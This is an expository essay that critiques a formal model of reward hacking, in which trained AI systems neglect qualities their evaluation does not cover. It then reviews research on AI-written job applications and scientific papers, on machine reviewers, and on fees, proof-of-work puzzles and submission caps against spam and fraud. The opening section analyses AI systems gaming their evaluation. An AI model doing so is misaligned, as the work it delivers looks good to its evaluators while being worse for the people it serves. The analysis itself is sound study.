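In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that patches cannot end this problem. They adapt Holmström and Milgrom's theory of jobs with several parts and claim to prove that any trained AI system will neglect the qualities its evaluation doesn't cover.

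The main proof rests on four assumptions. The work has more than one quality that matters, the evaluation covers fewer qualities than matter, the system responds to the evaluation, and its resources are limited. Wang and Huang consider these undeniable. They also assume that each quality improves with effort but at a diminishing rate, and that the system behaves as if it gave each quality a weight:

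- covered by the evaluation: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w
- not covered: (1 − λ) × w

Here w is the quality's true value, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ is how much the system's behaviour depends on the evaluation rather than on what its developers want.

Suppose an answer should be clear and accurate, the two matter equally, and the evaluation measures only clarity. Let w and r be 1, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. Total quality is then highest when effort is divided equally. If λ is 0.5, clarity has a weight of 1 and accuracy 0.5, so clarity gets 80% of the effort and total quality is about 5% below its maximum. If λ is 0.9, clarity gets 99% of the effort and the loss is about 23%.

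The distortion is inevitable under these assumptions, but it can be small. The proof does not show that a particular system's neglect is serious, and it does not rule out developers reducing that neglect by covering more qualities or lowering λ.

Wang and Huang also propose an index to predict which qualities a system will neglect. It divides the weight the system gives a quality by what that quality is worth. They state that a covered quality with an index below 1 will get too little effort, but the example shows that this can fail. If the evaluation rewards clarity at 0.9 instead of 1 and λ is 0.5, the index for clarity is 0.95, yet clarity still gets 78% of the effort when it should get half. Whether clarity gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with that of accuracy, which is 0.5.

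The argument explains length bias if the score rewards detail more than readers value it. It fits padding less well, because people in the model want more of every quality, and padding makes an answer worse.

A fifth assumption concerns agents. Each new tool can interact with the tools an agent already has, so the number of possible failures grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every tool and every pair of tools needs its own check, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. A team that runs five checks per tool covers 91% of the checks needed for 10 tools, but only 10% of those needed for 100. Wang and Huang conclude that coverage will approach zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs.

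One objection is that a single reward model could read everything the agent did and give one overall score. That score could depend on many qualities, and if it equalled the true value of the work, an agent that maximized it would divide its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang answer that one number can control only one dimension of quality, but their proof assumes that at least one quality has no effect on the score, which is a stronger assumption than it looks.

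A weaker assumption would be enough, because effort is also misdirected when the score reflects every quality but weights them in the wrong proportions. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied gave length far too much weight, so what matters in practice is how large such errors are and how strongly training exploits them. Wang and Huang's paper has no experiments, but it suggests giving the same model more tools and measuring whether the unscored qualities get worse.

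## Job applications and scientific papers after writing became cheap, 2022 to 2026

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began using language models to write the texts that employers and scientific reviewers judge. Writing a fluent page about a particular job or experiment used to take some knowledge and time, but now it took very little of either. According to Spence's model, such a page stops being evidence of quality once weak candidates can produce it as easily as strong ones. Researchers have been able to check this because websites hold millions of job applications and scientific papers from before and after the change.

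### A one-click letter writer

Employers use Freelancer.com to hire people for short remote jobs. Each applicant names a price and writes a brief cover letter, and the site ranks applicants mainly by a reputation score based on their past work and reviews. On April 19, 2023, without advance notice, the site launched the AI Bid Writer, which wrote a cover letter for a particular job in one click. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had.

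The economists Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye treated the launch as a natural experiment. The November 2026 version of *Signaling in the Age of AI* covers 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023, with an average of 51 applicants per job. The economists measured tailoring, or how closely an application's text matches the job advertisement, by comparing the TF-IDF word weights of the two texts. Before the launch, an application one standard deviation more tailored had a 17% higher chance of winning the job.

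About 65% of the workers with access tried the tool, and it produced 16.8% of all letters sent after the launch. Cui and colleagues compared how letters changed among workers with and without access. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. OpenAI had released a much better model, GPT-4, five weeks before the launch, so these estimates depend on the assumption that GPT-4's own effect on letters had levelled off within a month.

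Weaker writers gained the most. Workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation less tailored than average gained about one and a half times as much from access as the average worker, while those one standard deviation above average gained about half as much. Few workers edited the draft much, and workers sent more than three quarters of the letters within a minute of clicking the button. The same worker was more likely to win a job after spending longer on the draft, but this may be because workers took more trouble over jobs that suited them.

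### How employers responded

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks, in which the employer contacted the applicant for a private chat, fell by 52%. The average callback chance was roughly 7%. A letter one standard deviation more tailored had a chance about 0.49 percentage points higher before the launch and about 0.24 points higher afterwards. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

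Employers also gave less credit for tailoring in letters written without the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for those letters and by 70% for letters the tool wrote. So employers seem to have recognized some of the tool's letters and become suspicious of the rest. Workers who wrote their own letters therefore lost part of the benefit of doing so, though we can't tell exactly how much, because some letters written without the site's tool probably came from ChatGPT.

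Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened at every level of tailoring, including the levels that had been common before the launch. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that the tool pushed most letters up to a level where further tailoring no longer mattered to employers. Experienced employers also adjusted more. The link fell by 51% among those who had hired somebody on the site shortly before the launch, compared with 28% among the others.

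Employers instead gave reputation 22% more weight in callbacks, but hardly changed its weight in final offers. The researchers detected no change in the share of jobs filled, the share completed, the prices workers asked or the prices employers paid. Workers with access to the tool may have received about 5% more callbacks, but that estimate does not hold if its assumptions are slightly wrong.

### What ninety seconds of writing revealed

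Another study of the same site suggests why employers had cared about tailoring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined 2.7 million applications for coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. They scored each application from 0 to 18 by having a language model answer nine questions about it, rather than by comparing words. One question was whether the worker had evidently read the details of the job. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a letter nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

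The site's click records also showed how long each worker took to apply after opening the advertisement. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half, but applications that took longer tended to be better tailored, and workers who spent longer were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating.

After language models spread, the time an applicant spent on an application still predicted a five-star rating for the job almost as well as before. But employers can't see that time, and they could no longer infer it from the text. Among applications the site's tool wrote, those that took longer scored lower. The score also stopped predicting whether the worker would do the job well.

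Galdin and Silbert expressed employers' preferences in dollars by calculating how much a worker would have to cut their price to gain the same advantage.

| One standard deviation more of | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Application score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Application scores became more spread out, with a standard deviation of 4.63 in the later period compared with 2.96 before, so employers did not lose interest because of applications looking alike. Employers could still tell good applications from bad ones, but a good application was no longer evidence of a good worker.

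The shift to reputation is much larger here than the 22% that Cui and colleagues found, perhaps because the data run later and employers had another year to adjust. Giving more weight to work history is hard on newcomers, and people who had never won a job on the site sent 21% of the applications after ChatGPT, up from 13% before.

### A simulated market without letters

These comparisons don't show whether employers hired worse workers, so Galdin and Silbert built a model to estimate it. As in Spence's model, able workers find it easier to produce a good signal. Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without letters. Workers could only name a price, and employers could see only that price and a few facts such as reputation and country.

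In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. This happened partly because employers couldn't recognize the able workers, and partly because able workers tended to need higher pay to accept a job. A good letter had let them charge more, but when they had to compete mainly on price, many lost to less able workers who charged less. The hiring rate fell most, by 24%, for workers who were both able and expensive.

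Average pay fell by 5%, and employers filled 1.5% fewer jobs. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer had to spend any time on letters. Employers were very slightly better off, because lower pay roughly made up for the lower ability of the workers they hired.

### Why the simulation and the rollout differ

The two studies mostly measure different things, so the simulation can predict serious damage even though Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring. The simulation also predicts almost no change in the number of jobs filled. Employers can fill as many jobs as before and still choose worse workers, and Cui and colleagues could not have detected this because they had no measure of ability.

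The simulated change is also larger than the real one. The simulation removes every letter and assumes that everyone has fully adapted. In practice, the AI Bid Writer wrote about a sixth of the letters, and the data end five months after its launch. Employers in that period still gave tailoring about half its former weight when choosing whom to contact. A 5% fall in pay might take longer to appear, or might never appear if letters keep some of their value.

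The simulation also holds everything else constant to isolate the effect of losing the letters. Real workers can use a language model for the coding as well as the application, and real employers can use one to do a simple job themselves instead of hiring. Either change could hide or offset the damage from uninformative letters.

The two studies disagree about reputation. Cui and colleagues suggest that hiring held steady because employers partly replaced letters with workers' histories. In Galdin and Silbert's model, employers have little to replace letters with, because reputation and the other visible facts account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. The application score accounts for about 30% (a correlation of 0.55).

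However, the model infers ability from the price a worker asked and the time they spent applying, so a worker who spent longer only because they had more free time would count as more able. This may make letters look like a better guide to ability than they were. In the same data, reputation clearly predicted five-star jobs, so it may be worth more than the 3% implies. The 19% and 14% are best read as estimates of what happens if letters become worthless and reputation can't replace them.

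A third study suggests that employers don't always turn to workers' histories. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, examined contracts on Upwork, a rival site. After ChatGPT's release, in the work most exposed to AI, the experience and skills described in workers' profiles predicted demand less well than before, and their hourly rates predicted it better. This resembles the simulated market, where price matters more. But workers can also polish their profiles with AI, which they can't do to a score based on past customers' reviews. Clients may also have decided that experience mattered less for work that AI could help anyone do, which could explain the result even if profiles were as reliable as before.

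### Dutch students and their cover letters

Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested cover letters for entry-level jobs in *Labor Market Signals*. They invited 137 students at two Dutch universities to write to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5 after a ten-minute guide to prompting it, and the others could not use any language model. Two recruiters from the company then graded each application without knowing about the two groups.

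ChatGPT raised the average grade recruiters gave students' application letters by 0.22 standard deviations, and the weakest letters gained the most. It didn't detectably raise the chance of an interview. The improvement was mostly in the opening and closing paragraphs, but recruiters' interest in an interview depended most on how clearly students wrote and how well they explained their motivation. Students also asked ChatGPT for help with the motivation section, but recruiters' grades for that section did not clearly improve.

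Letters written with ChatGPT had 37% fewer errors, but they used longer words and scored 12% lower on a standard readability measure. The experiment had only 137 students, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on interviews. When ChatGPT graded the letters, it consistently gave higher marks to the ones it had helped write, though it wasn't told which those were. A company that screened letters with ChatGPT would therefore have rewarded applicants for using it too.

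In a second experiment, 401 recruiters graded some of these letters. One group did not know that ChatGPT had been used, another knew that it had helped with some of the letters, and a third knew which ones. Recruiters in the second group tried to identify the letters written with ChatGPT and were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Recruiters who knew which letters had been written with ChatGPT did not penalize its use. But they graded the best human-written letters higher than did recruiters who knew only that some letters had involved ChatGPT, and they were more willing to interview the writers. Good writers are therefore at a disadvantage when evaluators suspect ChatGPT use but can't check for it, as on Freelancer.com. The result for the best letters is fragile because it rests on only four letters, two written with ChatGPT and two without.

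Using a model of hiring in which the best companies try to hire the best workers, the researchers estimated that distorted letters reduce the value the market produces by up to 0.8%. In *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, an article from the Shanghai university SUFE, Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the researchers, said that results based on ChatGPT 3.5 are probably conservative. The European Union is discussing whether to make applicants disclose their use of AI. If it does, he added, hiring may come to resemble the version of the experiment in which recruiters knew about it. That assumes applicants would tell the truth, since recruiters guess no better than chance and could not catch them if they lied.

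### More papers, and more complicated ones

Scientists also adopted language models quickly. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from the archives arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

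To identify AI-assisted papers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how its word choices differed from the originals. They then flagged later abstracts whose words looked more like the rewritten ones. An author counted as an adopter from their first flagged paper onwards. After adoption, authors posted considerably more papers than similar non-adopters.

| Archive | All adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
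|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +36% | +38% | +24% |
| bioRxiv | +53% | +89% | +40% |
| SSRN | +60% | +89% | +46% |

Names and institutions are only a rough guide to who speaks English as a first language, but the pattern is what we would expect if language models mainly save people the work of writing in a foreign language.

The researchers also compared the complexity of each paper's prose, based on the length of its sentences and words, with whether a journal or conference had published it by June 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers they had not flagged, but a lower chance among those they had. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

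Kusumegi and colleagues take this as confirmation that complex AI-written language often hides weak research. That is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. In the flagged papers with the most complex prose, the model may have done most of the writing, and the researchers may have been in a hurry or new to the field. Reviewers may also have marked down sound research because they disliked prose that sounded like ChatGPT.

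The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect, and that their detector is imperfect. It covers only abstracts, can't identify which co-author used a model, and almost certainly misses people who edit the model's text heavily. Those people may be the most careful users, in which case the flagged papers would be worse than AI-assisted papers in general. The output figures have a similar weakness, because the researchers can detect that someone has adopted AI only when that person posts a paper. Adoption will therefore often seem to begin in a productive period, whatever caused the productivity.

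### A reviewer that never changes

When complex prose stops predicting good reviews, reviewers may have stopped rewarding it, or the papers that contain it may have become worse. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, tried to separate these explanations using machine reviews, whose standards could not have changed. Other researchers had generated 81,850 of these reviews between February and April 2025, using one family of language models and one prompt, for papers submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2025. They covered the same conferences as 124,615 human reviews.

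If the link between long words and the machine's scores changes between 2018 and 2025, the cause must be a change in the papers. If the link with human reviewers' scores changes by more, Zheng attributes the difference to the reviewers. Long words are those in the abstract with three or more syllables, excluding technical machine-learning terms, which mostly reflect a paper's topic. In the table, +0.142 means that an abstract with one standard deviation more long words scored 0.142 standard deviations higher, after allowing for its length, jargon and variety of sentence lengths.

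| Conference | Human reward | Machine reward | Average amount of long words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.142 | +0.080 | 32.7 |
| 2019 | +0.081 | +0.077 | 33.4 |
| 2020 | +0.018 | +0.101 | 34.3 |
| 2021 | +0.060 | +0.060 | 34.9 |
| 2022 | +0.080 | +0.113 | 35.7 |
| 2023 | +0.015 | +0.071 | 36.3 |
| 2024 | +0.024 | +0.063 | 40.7 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | +0.082 | 43.2 |

Between 2018 and 2025, the human reward for long words fell from +0.142 to −0.015, while the machine's stayed near +0.08. Single-year figures are noisy, and the 2018 figure is the highest in the series, with a standard error of 0.039, so comparing the first year with the last probably exaggerates the fall. Pooling the years gives a safer comparison. In 2018–2020, moving from a typical abstract to one with more long words than 90% of the others was associated with a human score 0.075 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.002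 in 2023–2025. For the machine, the increase was 0.109 in the earlier period and 0.094 in the later one.

Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 lists of random words. None showed a comparable fall, so human scores had not simply become noisier. People also continued to reward abstracts with varied sentence lengths, which the machine had never rewarded.

The comparison with random word lists does not rule out a more serious objection. Suppose human reviewers always judged only the research, which used to be better in papers with long words. If language models then gave weak papers the same vocabulary, long words would stop predicting human scores even though no reviewer had changed. A machine that rewards the words themselves would still give those papers higher scores. Random words would not reveal this, because they were never more common in good papers. Zheng concedes that using a fixed reviewer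 does not settle the matter, since the two kinds of reviewer may respond differently to a change in the papers.

The timing is some evidence against this objection. The human reward was already close to zero at the 2023 conference, whose papers were submitted before ChatGPT came out, and the use of long words jumped only at the 2024 conference. "The reviewers moved before the papers did," Zheng writes. If so, AI-written papers can't have caused the initial drop in that reward.

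But this result depends heavily on one year. The human reward fell by 0.065 between 2022 and 2023, with a standard error of about 0.03, and it had been nearly as low in 2020, long before ChatGPT. Zheng assumes that reviewers read the 2023 papers after ChatGPT's release. ICLR's reviewers usually write their first reviews in October and November, so many of those scores may predate ChatGPT, in which case they could not be a reaction to it.

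Whatever the cause, the human scores moved in the direction recommended in theories of underweighting, but not as far as a penalty. Zheng at first found that reviewers had begun to punish long words, but withdrew the claim when the effect vanished after controlling for other features. Six other findings were also withdrawn, including one that numbers in an abstract help a paper, because the program had been counting model names such as GPT-4o as numbers. A reward of about zero is compatible with the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found, since a penalty among AI-assisted papers and a reward among the others could cancel out.

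The machine also shows the risk to conferences of replacing reviewers with it. Its scores correlate with human scores at about 0.25, not far below the correlation of about 0.34 that studies of journals find between two human reviewers. The usual check, which compares total scores, would therefore make it look like an acceptable substitute. But authors could still raise their scores by using longer words, which no longer works on human reviewers. Zheng expects any model trained on old human reviews to have the same weakness, and to have it more strongly the older the reviews are.

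### Who gained

Making writing easier has benefits. On Freelancer.com and in the Dutch experiment, the people who had written the weakest letters improved the most, and scientists in Asia increased their output more than those in English-speaking countries. Authors who adopted language models cited 12% more books, and the papers they cited were somewhat newer and less famous, which suggests that the models helped them find useful work they would otherwise have missed.

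Some of the information that evaluators lost had nothing to do with quality. A reviewer who judges research partly by its prose will underrate a good chemist who learned English late. When a model brings everyone's English up to the same standard, the reviewer stops making that mistake but also loses whatever the prose showed about the author's care and knowledge. For a programming job, where the worker may never have to write another letter, removing that mistake could be a substantial benefit.

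Help with writing doesn't always make a text less informative, either. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Emma Wiles and colleagues gave some job seekers on a freelancing site a program that corrected the spelling and grammar of their résumés. Employers hired these job seekers more often than those without the program and were no less satisfied with their work. Abbas Nejad and colleagues say their own results differed because the program made each applicant's own words easier to read, whereas ChatGPT can also supply words the applicant would not have thought of.

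Galdin and Silbert draw a related distinction between writing to persuade and writing to inform. Applicants want the job whether or not they are suitable, so easier writing helps unsuitable applicants hide that they are unsuitable. An employer describing a job mostly wants suitable people to understand it and has little reason to mislead, so easier writing should help. The evidence that it helps employers is not encouraging so far. When Wiles and Horton gave employers AI help with job advertisements, the employers posted more jobs but made no more hires.

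The gains to weaker writers may also shrink as evaluators adapt. If employers rely more on reputation, a good programmer in Pakistan who now writes excellent letters may still lose to somebody with a long list of reviews. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that journals will likewise fall back on authors' names and universities, which would hurt many of the scientists the models had helped.

### When the model supplies the substance

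Most of these data are old by AI standards. The Dutch students used ChatGPT 3.5, the preprints and freelance applications end in the summer of 2024, and Zheng's newest papers went to the 2025 conference. At that time, models mainly changed how a text read. The models of 2026 can often do the work the text describes, such as writing the program an employer asked for or carrying out the analysis in a paper.

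Using a model to find results isn't necessarily gaming. If a result is real, it improves the paper and a reviewer is right to accept it, though a university that treats the paper as evidence of its author's ability may well be mistaken. Reviewing is also harder when the results are plausible as well as the prose, because reviewers have to check whether the results are right. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could help by verifying claims and looking for inconsistent methods, but the researchers don't know whether such tools would direct attention to the substance or create new problems.

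An applicant who attaches a working program shows the employer that the job can be done. But if all 50 applicants can attach one, the programs don't help the employer choose, and the cheapest applicant has the advantage. Hiring the cheapest may be right when the model would do nearly all of the work anyway, but it is a bad choice when the job will change along the way or when somebody has to notice that the model is wrong. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Galdin proposes live tests and also suggests that employers hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering them the rest. The worker could still use a model for that part, but the employer would see what the worker produces with it, including how they deal with mistakes and changed instructions.

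## Charging for each attempt: from email postage to submission caps, 1992 to 2026

Live tests and paid trials take up the employer's time as well as the applicant's. An evaluator who mainly wants fewer hopeless applications can instead require a fee or some computing time for each one, or limit how many each person may send.

### What a fee deters

Suppose a competition offers prizes of $500, and a cheat who enters a machine-written essay has a 0.1% chance of winning one. Each entry is worth 50 cents to the cheat on average, so the cheat would lose money on average if the fee were any higher. An honest entrant with a 20% chance would pay up to $100. Any fee between those two amounts would deter the cheat but not the honest entrant, who has more to gain for the same fee.

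The fee has to rise with the prize. If winning is worth $5,000, a cheat with the same 0.1% chance expects $5 from each entry, so a $1 fee won't stop them. The calculation also assumes that everyone can pay, but a $1 fee excludes good applicants who don't have a dollar or can't pay online. Even a $1 fee adds up to $200 for someone who applies for 200 jobs, and people who send that many applications are often out of work.

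Fees work best against cheats who rely on volume. At $1 per entry, someone who submits 10,000 essays and can expect to win ten $500 prizes would spend $10,000 to win $5,000. But someone who spends $2,000 on a single convincing fraud, with forged references and a 60% chance of winning $5,000, can expect a profit of $1,000 without the fee and $999 with it. The frauds that remain after a fee is introduced will therefore tend to be the well-made ones.

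A fee that deters some fakes can also lead evaluators to check less. Suppose an evaluator receives 96 honest applications, 100 crude fakes and 4 elaborate ones, and can detect either kind of fake only by spending $10 to check the application. Accepting a fake costs $200, so checking is worthwhile if more than 5% of applications are fake. At first the evaluator checks all 200 for $2,000 and accepts no fakes. A fee then drives out the crude fakes. Only 4% of the remaining applications are fake, so the evaluator stops checking and accepts all four elaborate fakes.

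The evaluator is better off, losing $800 to fraud instead of spending $2,000 on checks. But if the applications are for hospital jobs, the patients are worse off than before the fee. People will probably also submit more elaborate fakes once they learn that nobody is checking.

### Postage for email

The best-studied proposal of this kind, made by Dwork and Naor (1992) in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, was meant to stop junk email. One of them had come back from a short holiday to 241 messages. They rejected an ordinary fee because they did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp, and proposed instead that the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message. A few seconds of computing would hardly matter to someone sending one message, but a company sending millions of advertisements would run out of computer time.

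The puzzle set for each email must be fairly hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many at once must not reduce the work for each one. "Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail" (1992) suggests, among other puzzles, finding a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. If the prime is 23 and the puzzle is 13, one solution is 6, because 6 × 6 is 36, which leaves 13 when divided by 23. With a prime about 300 digits long, finding a solution takes about a thousand multiplications and checking it takes one. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender can't reuse the solution.

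Dwork and Naor also planned exemptions. Each user would keep a list of correspondents who could send them mail without solving a puzzle. A conference that wanted to email thousands of researchers could pay an agent who had a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles.

Adam Back proposed a similar system, Hashcash, in 1997 without knowing of their work. It needs no central authority. Back (2002) explains in *Hashcash* that it uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The sender's computer adds different endings to a text containing the recipient's address until the resulting string starts with the required number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected number of tries, so 20 zeros take about a million, but the recipient can check the answer by running the function once. The recipient's computer keeps a list of recent solutions so that nobody can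 use one twice.

### How hard the puzzle would have to be

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how much computing a proof-of-work system for email would have to require. They estimated that the average machine sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which they assumed would be exempt.

They first considered spammers who buy their own computers. A machine cost about $1 a day to run, and they assumed its owner would want another $1 in profit. Spammers were then charging advertisers about 0.005 cents per email, though the price had once been 0.1 cents, and advertisers could afford to pay that again. At three sales per 100,000 emails, the higher price comes to about $33 a sale, and a single mortgage lead was worth $50. At that price, a spammer earns $2 from 2,000 emails. To stop a machine from sending more than 2,000 a day, the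 puzzle for each email must take about 43 seconds.

Spammers could also steal computing time. Criminals had already used viruses to take over large numbers of machines, and it would be hard to notice that a hijacked machine was solving puzzles. If spammers controlled a million machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require puzzles that took 346 seconds each, limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. The average machine not controlled by spammers would then need almost six hours a day to solve the puzzles for its 60 emails.

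Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with the email that about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider sent on one day.

| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Most emails a spammer's machine may send per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Customers over the limit, by day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers over the limit, by hour | 5% | 13% |

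The daily figure in the first column allows for honest people's computers being up to four times slower than a spammer's. More customers exceed the hourly limits because many people turn on a computer shortly before sending email, whereas a spammer's machine can work all night.

Most customers would hardly have noticed the puzzles, since 93.5% of them sent fewer than 60 emails a day. But the heaviest honest users sent more than spammers could be allowed to, and an email system that blocks one customer in 100, or one in eight during a busy hour, is of little use to a business. Laurie and Clayton thought a workable scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest senders needed and what spammers could manage, but they found a factor of four to eight. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable.

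In a 2004 reply to Clayton, Adam Back explained that his system, Hashcash, already used solved puzzles to reduce the number of legitimate emails that filters blocked by mistake. The puzzles were optional, so a sender worried about a particular email could use computer time to solve one, and other people could ignore the system.

### Charging by reputation

Laurie and Clayton had assumed that every sender would face the same puzzle. Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, proposed giving known spammers and newcomers harder puzzles. In their main example, a new sender's puzzles take 350 seconds each until the filter has accepted 14 of the sender's emails, and 10 seconds each after that. If the filter flags a message as spam, the harder puzzles return for the next 14.

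Liu and Camp simulated a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate email. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message, while honest senders spent 52, mostly because of the filter's mistakes. At a 1% error rate, there is about a 13% chance that at least one of an honest sender's last 14 emails was wrongly flagged.

Under these rules, the filter can miss most spam and still keep the puzzles hard for spammers. If it catches only 30%, a spammer has less than a 1% chance of getting 14 messages in a row past it, and so has to solve a puzzle of full difficulty almost every time. Using the same filter only to delete spam would leave 70% of it in people's inboxes.

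False alarms matter much more. If the filter flagged 5% of legitimate email instead of 1%, an honest sender would face the longer computation about half the time, and the average would rise to about 184 seconds. Liu and Camp took their error rates from companies that sell filters and conceded that such figures may describe the companies' goals as much as their results.

Liu and Camp's scheme puts most of the burden on cheats, as the theory of honest signals recommends, but an honest newcomer still has to spend 82 minutes of computing on the first 14 emails. They justified this with a finding that more than 95% of email from previously unseen addresses was malicious. Newcomers who submit job applications or scientific papers are much more likely to be honest, so a heavy burden on all of them would be harder to defend.

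### The price of a fake review

Online shops unintentionally charge for fake reviews. Amazon labels a review as a verified purchase if the reviewer bought the product there, so a seller who wants a convincing fake has to arrange a real sale. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into Facebook groups where sellers arranged these sales, and identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The reviewer buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid the reviewer extra, on average $6.24.

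A fake review therefore costs the seller what the product costs to make, plus sales tax, the payment company's fee and Amazon's commission. Those last three total about 17.5% of the price in the categories where Amazon charges 8%. He and his colleagues compare two products that both sell for $25.

| | Worse product | Better product |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $15 | $20 |
| Cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
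| Profit on an ordinary sale | $8 | $3 |
| Extra sales needed to pay for the review | 2.4 | 8.1 |

This fee favors sellers of worse products, who pay less for each fake review and earn more from each customer it attracts. Sherry He and colleagues found little evidence for some economists' argument that good products might still gain more from fake reviews because a few early ones could start a run of satisfied customers. When sellers stopped buying reviews, their sales and average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for young products. Some of the customers who left one-star reviews may have been angry mainly because the fakes had raised their expectations, but a good product would probably have disappointed fewer of them.

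The price did limit some kinds of fraud. Few expensive products appeared in the groups, presumably because the seller has to give one away for each review. A fake one-star review of a competitor's product would also cost more, because the attacker would have to pay full retail price, and all the competitor's rivals would share the benefit.

Amazon deleted about half of the reviews on these products, but only after more than 100 days on average. Half of the sellers' campaigns lasted six days or less. Deleting reviews three months after the extra sales does little to change the calculation in the table, particularly for a seller who has moved on to another product.

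### The price of a fake account

A fake account can cost much less than a fake review. Most large sites text a code to a new user's phone, so creating many accounts requires many phone numbers. Businesses with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them. In December 2025, the University of Cambridge announced an index of the codes' prices in *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The paper behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

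The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column multiplies them by 1,140, the number of accounts in a bot network that another study found on X.

| Country | One verification | 1,140 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $5,620 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,694 |
| United States | $0.26 | $296 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $114 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $91 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. They suggest that similar rules elsewhere would discourage manipulation. Those rules would also affect honest people who have no ID or have good reasons not to give it to a phone company.

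A country's rules protect a site only if it matters where an account comes from. Someone who wants to influence Americans on Facebook can register accounts in Russia, and most readers won't notice. WhatsApp and Telegram show an account's phone number, so the buyer needs a local one. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a local account rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. Japan's price of $4.93 deters few buyers on those two sites because they can use Russian accounts for eight cents instead.

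The advertised prices also understate the real cost of buying from some sellers. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the first provider charges for failed attempts, a working account costs $1.24, nearly five times the listed price, which is still a small expense for someone running a fraud or an election campaign.

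### Caps on grant applications and papers

Research funders and conferences have mostly chosen caps over fees. A cap makes the first few attempts free and forbids the rest. It excludes nobody for lack of money, but it doesn't discourage anyone from submitting one bad paper.

In July 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced a cap on grant applications. The agency explained that some researchers had been submitting large numbers of them, according to UIC's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications at 6*. Since September 25, 2025, each lead researcher may submit six a year, according to Ohio State University's summary of the rule. Renewals and resubmissions count, but applications for training grants and conference grants do not.

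NIH also no longer accepts an application as the applicant's original work if AI has substantially written it. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco must certify that their applications are original, according to the university's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. A certification takes little effort to sign, so its value depends on whether anyone can detect a false one. The cap is much easier to enforce, because NIH only has to count applications.

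NIH does not seem to have published any results yet. A fall in applications would be easy to measure but wouldn't show that the agency now funds better research. The cap applies equally to a careful researcher who revises three rejected applications and to somebody who has a model write three new ones.

Machine learning conferences receive far more submissions. ICLR, whose reviews Zheng analysed, limited authors to 20 papers each for 2027. It also allowed each author only one paper that had no author qualified to review. The organizers found it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but feared that a lower limit would hurt junior researchers, who can't control how many papers their supervisors put their names on.

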